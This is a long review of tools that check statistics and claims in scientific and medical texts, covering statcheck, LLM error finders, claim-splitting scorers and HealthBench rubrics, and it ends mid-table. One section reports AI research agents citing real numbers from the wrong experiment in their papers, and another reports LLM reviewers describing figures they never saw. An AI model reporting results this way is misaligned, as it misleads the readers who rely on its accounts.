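Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with manual checks in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). The program correctly classified between 96.2% and 99.9% of the results it read, depending on its settings, but it read only about 60% of the tests in the papers.

Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, judged the program much more harshly. In a postscript from November 2017, he calculated from the same data that only 60.4% of its flags were correct and that it found only 51.8% of the inconsistent results. He gave the underlying counts in a comment on Nuijten's article. The last row of the table rests on his assumption that about 5% of the results the program didn't read were inconsistent, the same share as among those it did.

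| | Inconsistent | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29 | 19 |
| Read but not flagged | 5 | 632 |
| Not read (estimated) | 22 | 413 |

Of statcheck's 48 flags, 29 (60.4%) were right. It caught 29 of the 34 inconsistent results that it read, a sensitivity of 85.3%. Including the estimated 22 inconsistent results that it never read lowers this to 29 of 56, or 51.8%. Overall accuracy looks high because most results are consistent. On these counts, statcheck was right about 661 of the 685 results it read (96.5%), but a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 651 (95.0%).

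Both sides can therefore be right about the numbers. Authors who check a manuscript in strict APA format can expect about 85%, though that figure comes from a small sample of 34 errors. The 52% is more relevant to readers who learn only that a paper passed, because they don't know how many of its results the program read.

Schmidt's main objection concerns corrected p-values. Researchers who run several tests on the same data, or whose data violate an assumption of the test, often need to adjust p upward. With some of these corrections, they customarily report the original degrees of freedom next to the adjusted p, so statcheck recomputes p without the correction and finds a mismatch. One of Schmidt's papers gave p = .053 for F(3, 21) = 3.37, where F is another test statistic. statcheck recomputed p as .038 and warned of an error that might change the result's significance, although the paper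 was right. If Schmidt had left out the correction and reported .038, the program would have passed the result.

That paper received 18 flags, 4 of which pointed to real mistakes. Another paper he had co-written received 17, and only one was right. Both papers used corrections heavily, so these results show how badly the program can do on one type of study, not how it does on average.

Nuijten and colleagues at first found the names of such corrections in fewer than 1% of articles. In their validity study, they found that corrections were more common than that, and that results corrected in the way Schmidt describes often failed the check. But they concluded that corrections did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology. Schmidt reports a reanalysis by the psychologist Daniël Lakens that supports this conclusion. The reported p was too low in about two thirds of the errors,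 but corrections raise p, so they can account for at most a third. Lakens also found that most of the deviations were small.

The dispute became heated because the statcheck project posted its reports automatically on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, often anonymously. The German Psychological Society, DGP (2016), demanded that any post based on a false alarm be removed immediately. The developers replied in *Statcheck response* (2016) that their publications had clearly stated the program's shortcomings and that the papers' authors were free to comment on the posts. Each post warned that a person needed to inspect the results, but this left the inspection to authors who had never asked for the check, after the accusation was already public.

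Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested how statcheck reads text by giving it 187 short strings, each containing a made-up result. The program read ordinary results such as "t(12)=2.3, p<.05" correctly, but missed the same kind of result when he used a semicolon instead of a comma, put the degrees of freedom in square brackets or typed an extra space. It also misread many statistics it wasn't designed for. When he replaced the t with each letter of the alphabet in upper and lower case, it treated 43 of the 52 strings as chi-square tests.

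Böschen concludes that statcheck shouldn't serve as a spellchecker for statistics, because it doesn't detect a result with a typing error in its format. This is a weakness in a tool for catching typing errors. But he chose his test strings to expose failures, so they don't show how often such formats appear in real papers. Statcheck's own website warns about semicolons and square brackets, and about results in tables, which the program usually can't find.

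Despite these faults, the program seems to help when journals use it before publication. Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, compared two psychology journals that had adopted statcheck with two similar journals that hadn't. They examined more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 results from before and after the change. Inconsistencies, including those that affected significance, fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck. The journals were not randomly assigned, however, and those that adopted statcheck may have introduced other reforms around the same time. The comparison also covers only the type of error that statcheck checks for.

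When a journal runs the check, the author can compare a flagged number with the original output before anyone else sees it, so a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve.

### What language models add to these tools

Statcheck's main practical weakness is that it can't read results in other formats, but language models are good at reading varied text. In a bachelor's thesis, Pleunes had a model extract the statistics and then recomputed the p-values. In articles whose web version contained all the results, this method found 98.4% of the results and was 97 to 99% accurate in judging whether they were consistent. If larger tests confirm this, the method would address much of Böschen's objection. It would not solve the problem of corrected p-values unless the model also noticed the correction.

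The same approach worked poorly for GRIM. A paper may give the mean in a table, the sample size in the methods section, and the fact that people answered in whole numbers where it describes the questionnaire. The model often failed to connect these details, or couldn't tell whether the test applied to a given mean. Finding the inputs is most of the work in GRIM, since the arithmetic takes seconds by hand.

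Kurate, Vowels and Cummins's system for rating the quality of clinical studies, had similar trouble with numbers. It extracted the correct p-value in 21 of 22 cases, but the correct confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) in only 19 of 30, partly because most of the numerical passages contained more than one number. Extraction errors like these make any arithmetic check that uses the numbers less reliable.

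Models can also compare a paper with other documents. Before a study begins, researchers often file a registration, a public record of what they plan to measure and how they will analyse it. Suppose researchers register deaths as a trial's main outcome, find no difference, and then present hospital visits as the main outcome because those fell. Every number in the paper may be correct, so statcheck and GRIM would find nothing wrong. RegCheck looks for such changes by comparing registrations with the resulting papers. Vowels and Cummins point to growing evidence that most registrations go unchecked during peer review, so even an imperfect comparison could help. An expert still has to decide whether the researchers had a good reason for the change.

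Metacheck combines automated checks in one framework, and developers can add new ones. INSPECT-AI uses a language model to help people apply INSPECT-SR, a set of questions about whether a randomised trial is trustworthy.

Kurate applied fixed rules and model graders to 4,347 medical papers. It accepted 225 as evidence, excluded 2,287 and left the remaining 1,835 (42%) for a person to review. A person also needs to check at least a sample of the accepted and excluded papers, because the evaluation against expert labels tested only whether Kurate had extracted information correctly.

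### Searching whole papers for errors

A language model can also read a whole paper and look for any kind of mistake. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built such a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. One copy of the model listed possible errors, and a second rechecked each one and discarded those it judged false. The researchers told both copies to report only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations, or text that contradicts a table. The checker found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers.

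The researchers judged all 316 flags in 60 papers where the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). An author using the checker on a similar paper would therefore read about five flags and reject about one, which is little work. The researchers were evaluating their own system, though, and might have been inclined to confirm its flags.

In one confirmed mistake, a paper said a dataset had 30 million pairs of items, when it had about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training. A consistency check couldn't have caught this mistake, because the figure conflicted with an outside fact, not with anything else in the paper.

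To measure missed errors, the researchers inserted 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, ranging from 54% of wrong cross-references to 67% of mathematical errors. If these rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about six or seven errors, and the checker would find about four. This estimate is rough because inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

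The checker was less reliable at distinguishing serious mistakes from minor ones. The researchers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially serious, but the checker had marked only 62 of those 86 as serious. A reader who looked only at the flags marked serious would miss more than a quarter of the potentially serious mistakes.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv with a note explaining the critical mistake, rather than on papers with inserted errors. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found the mistake in about half of the papers, for six to eight cents per paper. But two other model runs that judged its reports agreed that only about 30% described real problems.

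Two models judged whether o3 had found the known mistake in each paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 80% of the papers as successes, and o3 itself marked 50%. Zhang and Abernethy counted a success only if both agreed. The judges only had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, so a gap this large suggests that a study with a single model as judge could overstate its results considerably.

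Language models find fewer errors when they aren't asked to look for them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to an AI conference and asked two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, to review them. In ordinary reviews, the models mentioned 12.1% of the errors. When told to cross-check the paper's numbers and figures, they mentioned 22.2%.

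In the ordinary reviews, neither model flagged any of the obvious errors in which the text reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Giving the models the figures lowered the detection rate. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

| Test | Errors to find | Instruction | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
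| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 inserted | Find objective mistakes | 60% |
| Zhang and Abernethy, best model | 245 known critical mistakes | List up to five critical problems | 48–51% |
| Alharbi | 145 inserted | Write a review | 12% |
| | | Write a review and cross-check | 22% |

Alharbi tested older and weaker models than GPT-5, so the instruction explains only part of the gap between his results and those of Bianchi and colleagues. Models have improved since all three tests, and current ones would probably find more errors. The comparison between Alharbi's two instructions is more reliable, because he used the same models and errors for both. An editor who receives an AI-written review with no complaints about the numbers shouldn't assume the model checked them.

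### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

AI agents can now run experiments and write papers about them. Because the agent leaves behind its code, logs and result files, software can trace a number in the text to the experiment that produced it. Most published papers don't allow this check.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems. A model grader had passed only 21 of the 135 resulting papers on integrity. The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the claims without proper support gave a number that existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Commentators had tended to describe such integrity failures as fabrication.

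For example, an agent might write that its method classified 84% of test images correctly, when the 84% in its files is the accuracy on the training images. The claim is as false as if the agent had invented the number. A simple program that searches the files for "84" would accept it. In the labelled sample, a search of this kind accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. Like a check that a cited paper exists, it does not test whether the source supports the claim.

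Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a deterministic checker that uses the words around a reported number as well as the number itself. The checker scores how well those words identify a particular entry in the result files, for example by its method, dataset and measure. It also scores decoys, which are nearby numbers that could be confused with the claim, and certifies the claim only if the proposed source scores clearly higher than they do.

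Human labellers agreed that 78 of the 85 certified claims (92%) were traceable to the right source, but the checker certified only 23% of the claims it examined. The labellers could also trace between 57% and 72% of the uncertified claims, depending on the sample, so a person who treated every uncertified claim as false would reject more traceable claims than untraceable ones. A model grader given the same evidence accepted more of the traceable claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

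The checker can spare a reviewer from tracing roughly a quarter of the numbers. Tracing the rest is slow but mostly requires someone who can read result files, not a leading expert in the field. The overall integrity verdicts are less reliable. When the researchers regraded 30 of the papers with a different model and setup, twice as many passed.

### Errors that leave the numbers intact

Suppose the result from the start of this section, t(28) = 2.20, p = .036, came from a study of exercise and depression. Fifteen people joined an exercise class and fifteen didn't, and those who joined had fewer symptoms after two months. statcheck recomputes the same p-value, both means pass the GRIM test, and the paper matches its registration.

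The people in the class chose to join, and perhaps they had the energy to do so because they were less depressed to begin with. This is confounding, where a difference between the groups other than the treatment may explain the result. Recomputing p can't reveal confounding, because p measures how surprising the difference in results would be if chance alone were at work, not what caused it.

Assigning people at random would deal with the confounding, but the researchers might still choose a poor comparison. If the other group received no treatment, the study could show that exercise is better than nothing, but a doctor would want to know whether it is better than the therapy or drug the patient would otherwise get. The researchers might also conclude that exercise prevents depression, although everyone in the study already had it. The line of statistics would look the same in each case.

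A language model can raise such objections because it reads the description of the study as well as the numbers, but there is no way to tell whether its objections are right without an expert. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore choices of experimental design and look only for mistakes with a clear right answer. Zhang and Abernethy could include flawed designs only because they used withdrawn papers whose authors had admitted the flaws. Zhang and Abernethy also removed cases that nobody could be expected to detect from the paper alone, such as bugs in the code or unreliable raw data. The success rates in these studies therefore can't be applied to doubtful choices that an author would defend.

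Invented data are hard to detect for a different reason. Someone who makes up a mean and a p-value may well produce inconsistent numbers, which GRIM or statcheck might catch. But if a fraudster invents thirty scores and runs a real test on them, the mean, standard deviation and p-value will agree because they were all calculated from the same scores.

Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, built a detector that looks for signs of invented results in the style of the numbers. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers on language processing with invented results and compared them with 1,012 papers by people. The detector measures, among other things, whether the digits in a table are unusual given its headings and row labels. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random fabricated paper as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 99% on papers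 by GPT-4o and 88% on papers by the newer GPT-5.2, whose papers it hadn't seen in training. Three doctoral students who looked at individual tables scored 66%.

The detector could help investigators choose which papers to examine, but it recognises patterns typical of particular models in one field. People wrote all the genuine papers in the test and models wrote all the invented ones, so the test can't show how the detector would classify an honest paper that a model helped to write. The detector might also miss a paper by a researcher who ran a real experiment and changed three unwelcome results. To establish fraud, an investigator would have to ask for the raw data and find out how the researchers collected them.

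## Does splitting an answer into small claims make it checkable?

A model's answer to a medical question can contain dozens of statements, many without a citation. A doctor who must accept or reject the whole answer can easily miss one wrong dose in a page of good advice. Researchers therefore split the answer into sub-claims, short statements that a person or program can check one at a time. SourceCheckup used this method to test whether cited web pages supported medical answers. Other systems search for evidence on their own, so they can also check statements that have no citation.

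### From an answer to a score

Suppose a hospital summary contains the sentence "He switched from apixaban to warfarin in March because of a rash, and has had no bleeding since." A typical system checks it in five steps.

1. A language model splits the sentence into single facts: he switched drugs, he did so in March, a rash was the reason, and he has had no bleeding since.
2. The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "He has had no bleeding since" becomes "The patient has had no bleeding since he switched to warfarin in March."
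3. Software searches for evidence on each sub-claim, for example in the patient's notes, in an encyclopaedia or on the web.
4. A model grader compares the sub-claim with the evidence and marks it supported, contradicted or not addressed. Some systems use only two verdicts, supported and not supported.
5. The system combines the verdicts into one result for the whole answer.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the first two steps should achieve. Each sub-claim must follow from the original sentence, make sense alone, be something evidence could show to be true or false, and contain about as much detail as the grader can handle. Together, the sub-claims must include every checkable fact in the sentence.

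The usual score is the percentage of sub-claims that are supported, so an answer with 36 supported sub-claims out of 40 gets 90%. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this score popular with *FActScore*. They split biographies written by language models into individual facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFE, a system that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE gave the same verdict as paid crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts, at less than a twentieth of the cost. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. But the workers weren't experts, and checking where someone was born takes much less interpretation than checking whether a drug suits a patient.

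Small claims seem easier to judge consistently. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade the same material against Wikipedia. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78 to 0.84 on single claims but 0.63 to 0.70 on whole sentences, probably because a sentence can be partly right. Even when the two models agree, they may be making the same mistake.

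### How well models split text

Three teams have checked the splitting step by hand. Bouchard and colleagues examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from biographies and from texts on science and geography. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) examined 120 passages, mostly about a sentence long, from answers to veterinary questions. In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examined 50 sets of claims from medical answers.

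| Study | Sample | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and colleagues | 410 claims | 1 unfaithful to the text, 13 unclear on their own, 3 facts missing |
| Kartáč and colleagues | 120 passages | 5 with a slightly changed meaning, 3 not fully split, 2 with unclear references, 1 uninformative |
| Ji and colleagues | 50 claim sets | 12 split too finely, 8 not finely enough, 3 with an invented claim |

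The medical results look much worse partly because each set usually contains several claims, any of which could have a problem. Ji and colleagues also used small models they had trained to imitate GPT-4.1. In all three studies, the researchers checked their own systems.

Most of the problems had little effect on the final score. When Kartáč and colleagues corrected the faulty splits by hand and rescored the passages, the scores changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

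Splitting an answer too finely can change its score, though Ji and colleagues consider it harmless because the grader can still check each piece. In one of their examples, the model turned a single fact about how metformin works into two overlapping claims. An answer with one true claim and one false one scores 50%. Splitting the true claim in two raises the score to 67% without changing the answer.

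Nobody has settled how small a sub-claim should be. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, a splitter in the style of FActScore produced an average of 22.9 sub-claims per text, their own splitter produced 8.1, and a third method produced 1.7. Scores from systems with different splitters therefore aren't comparable, even on the same answer.

Splitting also requires less expertise than the other steps, because a careful reader can tell whether a list of claims matches a paragraph without knowing whether any of the claims are true.

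### Forty claims at 98%

Even when a high share of claims are right, most answers can contain an error. If an answer makes 40 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Across many such answers, about 98% of the claims would be right, but more than half of the answers would contain an error. For a 95% chance of no errors, each claim would need a 99.87% chance of being right.

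In practice, errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get ten facts wrong in one biography and the rest of its biographies right. Bouchard and colleagues report figures that fit this pattern. A model grader accepted 72% of the claims and 46% of the sentences in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged about five claims per sentence. If errors were independent, only about 20% of five-claim sentences would be free of them. Some of the difference comes from short sentences, which contain fewer claims, but errors probably also cluster. When they do, more answers are free of errors than the 45% calculation suggests, and the faulty ones contain more errors each.

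A stricter way to combine the verdicts is to accept a text only if every sub-claim passes. Magomere and colleagues use this rule for their tests on sentences and short passages. It suits a hospital better than an average does, but a single false alarm is enough to reject a whole answer. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of true sub-claims, independently of one another, would reject 55% of fully correct answers with 40 sub-claims, 37% of those with 23, and 15% of those with 8. The choice of splitter therefore affects how many correct answers an expert has to recheck.

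Bouchard and colleagues compared scoring each response by the average certainty of its claims with scoring it by its least certain claim. The average tracked the share of correct claims better, which is unsurprising because that share is itself an average. They note that the lowest score may still be better in high-risk uses, where one unsupported claim matters more than overall quality.

### When splitting improves the final verdict

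Checking the parts of a claim doesn't always help a model judge the whole. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied 399 complex claims from Twitter about breaking news, split into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, then judged whether each original claim was true or false. The researchers left out claims whose truth had never been settled.

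The table gives the macro F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the verdicts "true" and "false".

| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence and correct labels | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence and labels predicted by the model | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence and no labels | 0.549 |
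| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated for each, and correct labels | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated for each, and predicted labels | 0.434 |

Splitting clearly helped only when people had already done most of the checking by picking out the evidence for each sub-claim and labelling it correctly. When the model received all the evidence after every sub-claim, along with its own earlier verdicts, it did far worse than with the unsplit claim.

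The researchers also tested claim splitting on two fact-checking collections for which nobody had matched the evidence or labelled the sub-claims. Macro F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on the collection that covers many subjects and hardly changed on the one about COVID-19.

Even with a correct label for every part, the model reached only 0.627, so combining the parts was hard in itself. The labels may partly explain the low score, because different annotators judged the original claims and the sub-claims. The study also tested one fairly small model on news rumours, and current models would probably combine the verdicts better.

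Akhter and colleagues argue that a sub-claim checker should return "unverified" rather than risk a wrong verdict, but their results give this advice little support. They compared a cautious checker, which returned "unverified" for 35% of sub-claims, with one that did so for 16%. The final scores differed by about 0.01, much less than the variation between runs. The cautious checker also caught only 4% of the false sub-claims, against 31% for the other, so it would serve a doctor badly.

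Splitting did better on veterinary answers. In the study by Kartáč and colleagues, the model that wrote each answer also attached short source excerpts to each passage, so the grader had little irrelevant text to read. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the grader, scores built from sub-claims correlated at 0.76 with scores based on veterinary experts' verdicts, compared with 0.46 when the same model scored each passage in one go. The comparison gives splitting an advantage, because the researchers used the same formula to calculate the experts' scores from sub-claims. Still, the results fit Akhter and colleagues' finding that the evidence has to match the sub-claim.

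### A patient's record and the medical literature

The method works well when all the relevant evidence is in one place. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built VeriFact to check the account of a hospital stay that doctors write when a patient goes home. It splits the account into statements, retrieves related facts from the patient's own notes, and has a language model mark each statement supported, not supported or not addressed. To test it, clinicians labelled about 13,000 statements about 100 patients, drawn from accounts written by doctors and by a language model.

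VeriFact's best configuration agreed with the clinicians' combined and adjudicated verdicts 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. The researchers suggest that VeriFact may check facts better than the average clinician.

The two percentages don't establish that. One compares a clinician with another fallible clinician, and the other compares VeriFact with a combined verdict from which the researchers had removed many individual mistakes. Suppose two clinicians each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 94% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would agree with each other only 89% of the time, but each would match a perfect answer key 94% of the time, slightly more often than VeriFact matched the combined verdicts. A fair comparison would score an individual clinician against the combined verdicts of other clinicians.

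VeriFact's result is still impressive because it suggests that software can do much of a tedious task about as well as the people who now do it. At 92.7% agreement, its verdicts would differ from the clinicians' on about three statements in an account of 40. A hospital would also need to know the sensitivity, which overall agreement doesn't give.

A closed record suits this method because software can search all of it. If an account mentions a penicillin allergy and no note does, a clinician has good reason to doubt the statement. The notes also concern the right patient, so nobody has to decide whether a result in younger men applies to her. But the record can be wrong or incomplete. If a nurse enters the wrong allergy and colleagues copy it into later notes, the checker will find several notes that support it. The checker will also mark a true statement as not addressed if a doctor knows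 it but nobody wrote it down.

In the open literature, a failed search shows much less. The right study may use different words or be behind a paywall, and two good studies may contradict each other. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o judge the same medical claims against the same retrieved passages. The models gave the same verdict on 96% of claims for questions drawn from research abstracts, but on only 32% for questions people posted on Reddit. Perhaps the passages seldom addressed the posters' long, personal questions directly, so the models had to decide how far general evidence applied.

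A claim can also match the retrieved text and still be dangerously wrong. One example in the same study is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. A retrieved passage about aspirin and fever might seem to support it, but aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness, in these children. The study's system also looks up the drug and the disease in a database of known medical relationships, and assigns the claim lower confidence if the two sources conflict.

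The database helps only if it is fairly complete. One built for finding new uses for existing drugs covered 63% of the pairs of terms in the claims, and adding it raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 29% to 34%. A broader collection covered 94% and lowered that share to 25%. Ji and colleagues attribute the increase to claims wrongly marked as contradicted because the smaller database lacked the relevant entry. Citation checkers have the same problem when they treat a missing index entry as evidence that a citation is fake.

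The evidence that the broader database made the verdicts more accurate is hard to interpret. On claims where the two methods gave opposite verdicts, the researchers report that people agreed with the combined method 69.8% of the time and with the text-only method 63.4% of the time. Those rates add up to more than 100%, even though a person can't agree with two opposite verdicts on the same claim.

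### Statements in an AI-written research report

Scientific reports mix claims that a reader can look up with claims that nobody has made before. Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, works on a research question for up to 12 hours. It analyses a dataset, searches the literature, and writes a report that links its statements to code or papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists rate 102 statements from three of these reports. The scientists rated 79.4% of them accurate. The table shows the counts that fit the published percentages.

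| Type of statement | Accurate | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |

A scientist can check a statement about the data by rerunning the analysis, and a statement about the literature by reading the papers. A synthesis statement combines several findings into an interpretation, such as a proposed cause of a disease. If the interpretation is new, no paper contains it, so the scientist has to judge whether it follows from the findings.

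With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy of such statements could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Still, the gap in accuracy between synthesis and data analysis is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it matters because people read such a report mainly for its conclusions. A perfect automated check of the data and literature statements would have caught 13 of the 21 errors, but an expert would still have had to find the other eight, which were in the syntheses.

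### A summary that leaves out a contraindication

Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise metformin treatment for a woman with type 2 diabetes, and gets this answer:

> Metformin is a common first choice for type 2 diabetes. It lowers blood sugar mainly by reducing the amount of glucose the liver makes. On its own, it rarely causes dangerously low blood sugar. Nausea and diarrhoea are common at first. Taking it with meals helps.

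Every sentence is true, and a good checker would give the summary 100%. But the woman has severe kidney disease, with a filtration rate (a standard measure of kidney function) of 22. Metformin is contraindicated below 30, because the drug can build up and contribute to a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The summary omits this warning. It would also have scored 100% with the warning included, so the score can't distinguish the dangerous summary from the safe one.

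A better grader wouldn't solve this problem, because the missing warning never becomes a sub-claim. Kartáč and colleagues state that their method does not address omissions.

Jerry Wei and colleagues tried to reward completeness by adding a second measure to SAFE. A user chooses how many facts an answer should contain, and the answer loses marks if it has fewer supported facts than that. This discourages very short answers, but any true fact counts. With a target of five facts, the metformin summary would get full marks without the warning.

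Removing doubtful claims can make omissions worse. Bouchard and colleagues score each claim by how consistently a model repeats it when answering the same question several times, then drop the least consistent claims. In one test, dropping half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Of every 100 original claims, the filter removed about 23 wrong ones and 27 correct ones, leaving about 45 correct claims out of 50. That loss may be acceptable in a biography, but in a treatment summary one of the missing claims could be the warning about kidney disease.

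To detect an omission, a checker needs a list of what the answer should contain. Ji and colleagues count the claims in a reference answer that the evidence supports, but someone has to supply the reference. An expert can also write a criterion in advance, such as "warns about kidney disease". For a hospital summary, software could split the patient's whole record into facts and list the ones the summary leaves out. Most of those facts don't belong in a summary, so a doctor would still have to pick out the few that matter.

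### True premises and a false conclusion

Consider three statements about patients who have had a heart attack:

- Patients with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher risk of death.
- Flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats.
- Flecainide therefore lowers the risk of death.

The first two claims are true, and doctors once prescribed such drugs on this reasoning. Then a large trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, found that more patients died on flecainide or a similar drug than on placebo.

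A checker could catch this error today if the splitter keeps the conclusion as a separate claim and the search finds the trial. Magomere and colleagues have their model identify causal and other links before it splits a sentence, so that words such as "therefore" aren't lost. Before the trial, a search would have found good support for both premises but no test of the conclusion. The correct verdict would have been "not addressed", and a cardiologist would have had to judge how strong the reasoning was.

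True statements can also mislead when they are combined. Suppose an answer includes the sentences "The patient started the new drug on Monday. Her liver failed on Thursday." Both may match her notes exactly, but a reader will probably infer that the drug caused the failure. If her liver tests were already getting worse the week before, the pair is misleading even though neither claim is false.

### Claims of unequal importance

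The usual score treats a wrong dose and a wrong publication year as equally serious. Kartáč and colleagues designed VetScore to correct this. A model rates how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). If w is this rating, the score is

1 − (sum of w^2.426 over unsupported claims) / (sum of w^2.426 over all claims).

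Because of the exponent, a claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1. When all five ratings are equally common, claims rated 5 carry half the total weight.

Suppose a passage gives a dose, rated 5, and three background facts, each rated 1. If only the dose lacks support, the usual score is 75% and VetScore is about 6%. If only one background fact lacks support, the usual score is still 75%, but VetScore is 98%. A vet would find the VetScore results much more useful.

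The ratings depend on judgements that experts don't fully share. Three experts judged each of nearly 5,000 claims. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 on whether the excerpts supported a claim and 0.46 on how harmful it could be. The disagreement over harm may reflect real differences between cases, since a small overdose that is harmless in a healthy dog could kill one with kidney disease.

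The weights also helped less than the example suggests. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the grader, the correlation with the experts' risk-weighted scores was 0.76 with the weights and 0.77 without them. The weights made a clear difference only when the researchers added up the unsupported harm in a passage instead of dividing it by the total. In that case, they raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.74. A vet could save time by using that sum to decide which passages to check first, but she would still have to judge the passages herself.

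### Value judgements

Many answers end with a statement that no evidence can settle, such as "the small benefit is worth the burden of weekly injections" or "the city should help renters before first-time buyers".

Bouchard and colleagues remove subjective claims before calculating a score, because the grader can't definitively verify them. This is sensible for measuring factual accuracy, but it can remove the most important sentence. For example, a policy brief might recommend helping renters and include 20 well-supported facts. If its author changed the recommendation to helping first-time buyers and left the facts alone, the score would stay at 100%.

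Keeping the recommendation in the score can be worse. A search may find an article by someone who shares the opinion, and a careless grader would mark the recommendation as supported. The policymaker would then see another writer's preference counted as a verified fact.

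## How does a physician-written rubric turn clinical judgement into a score?

If a doctor had written the criterion "warns about kidney disease" in advance, a grader could have caught the omission in the metformin summary. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used this method on a large scale in HealthBench, published in 2025.

### Two kinds of criteria

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations in which a patient or health worker asks for help, and the model being tested writes the next reply. OpenAI generated some of the conversations artificially and got others from people who were trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A group of 262 physicians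 from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

Physicians wrote most of these criteria for a single conversation each, and these can name the drug, dose or blood test that the patient needs. The other 34, called consensus criteria, describe general behaviour that several physicians agreed was important, such as referring people with emergency symptoms. OpenAI reuses them across conversations, and 3,671 of the 5,000 have at least one.

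Several physicians can debate 34 general statements, but they could hardly do the same for 48,000 specific ones. A general criterion, though, can't specify the right dose. Physicians can also agree that a behaviour matters but disagree about whether an answer shows it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians who applied the consensus criteria to models' answers gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases.

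For each criterion, a model grader reads the conversation and the answer and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader, and it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

### Scoring an answer to an emergency

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe things an answer shouldn't do. The score for one answer is

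(points for criteria met − penalties) / (maximum positive points).

An answer with enough penalties scores below zero. HealthBench averages the scores of all the conversations and then limits the average to between 0 and 1, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a free version of the test.

In this invented example, three models reply to a 58-year-old man who writes that he has had pressure in his chest and left arm for forty minutes. He ate a spicy dinner and wants to know if it is heartburn.

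- Answer A is "Call an ambulance now. You could be having a heart attack."
- Answer B explains the signs of a heart attack, asks about allergies and blood thinners before suggesting aspirin, and tells him to let his wife drive him to his doctor in the morning.
- Answer C says it is probably heartburn and recommends an antacid.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | Met | Not met | Not met |
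| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +7 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +5 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Asks about allergies and blood thinners before suggesting aspirin | +5 | Not met | Met | Not met |
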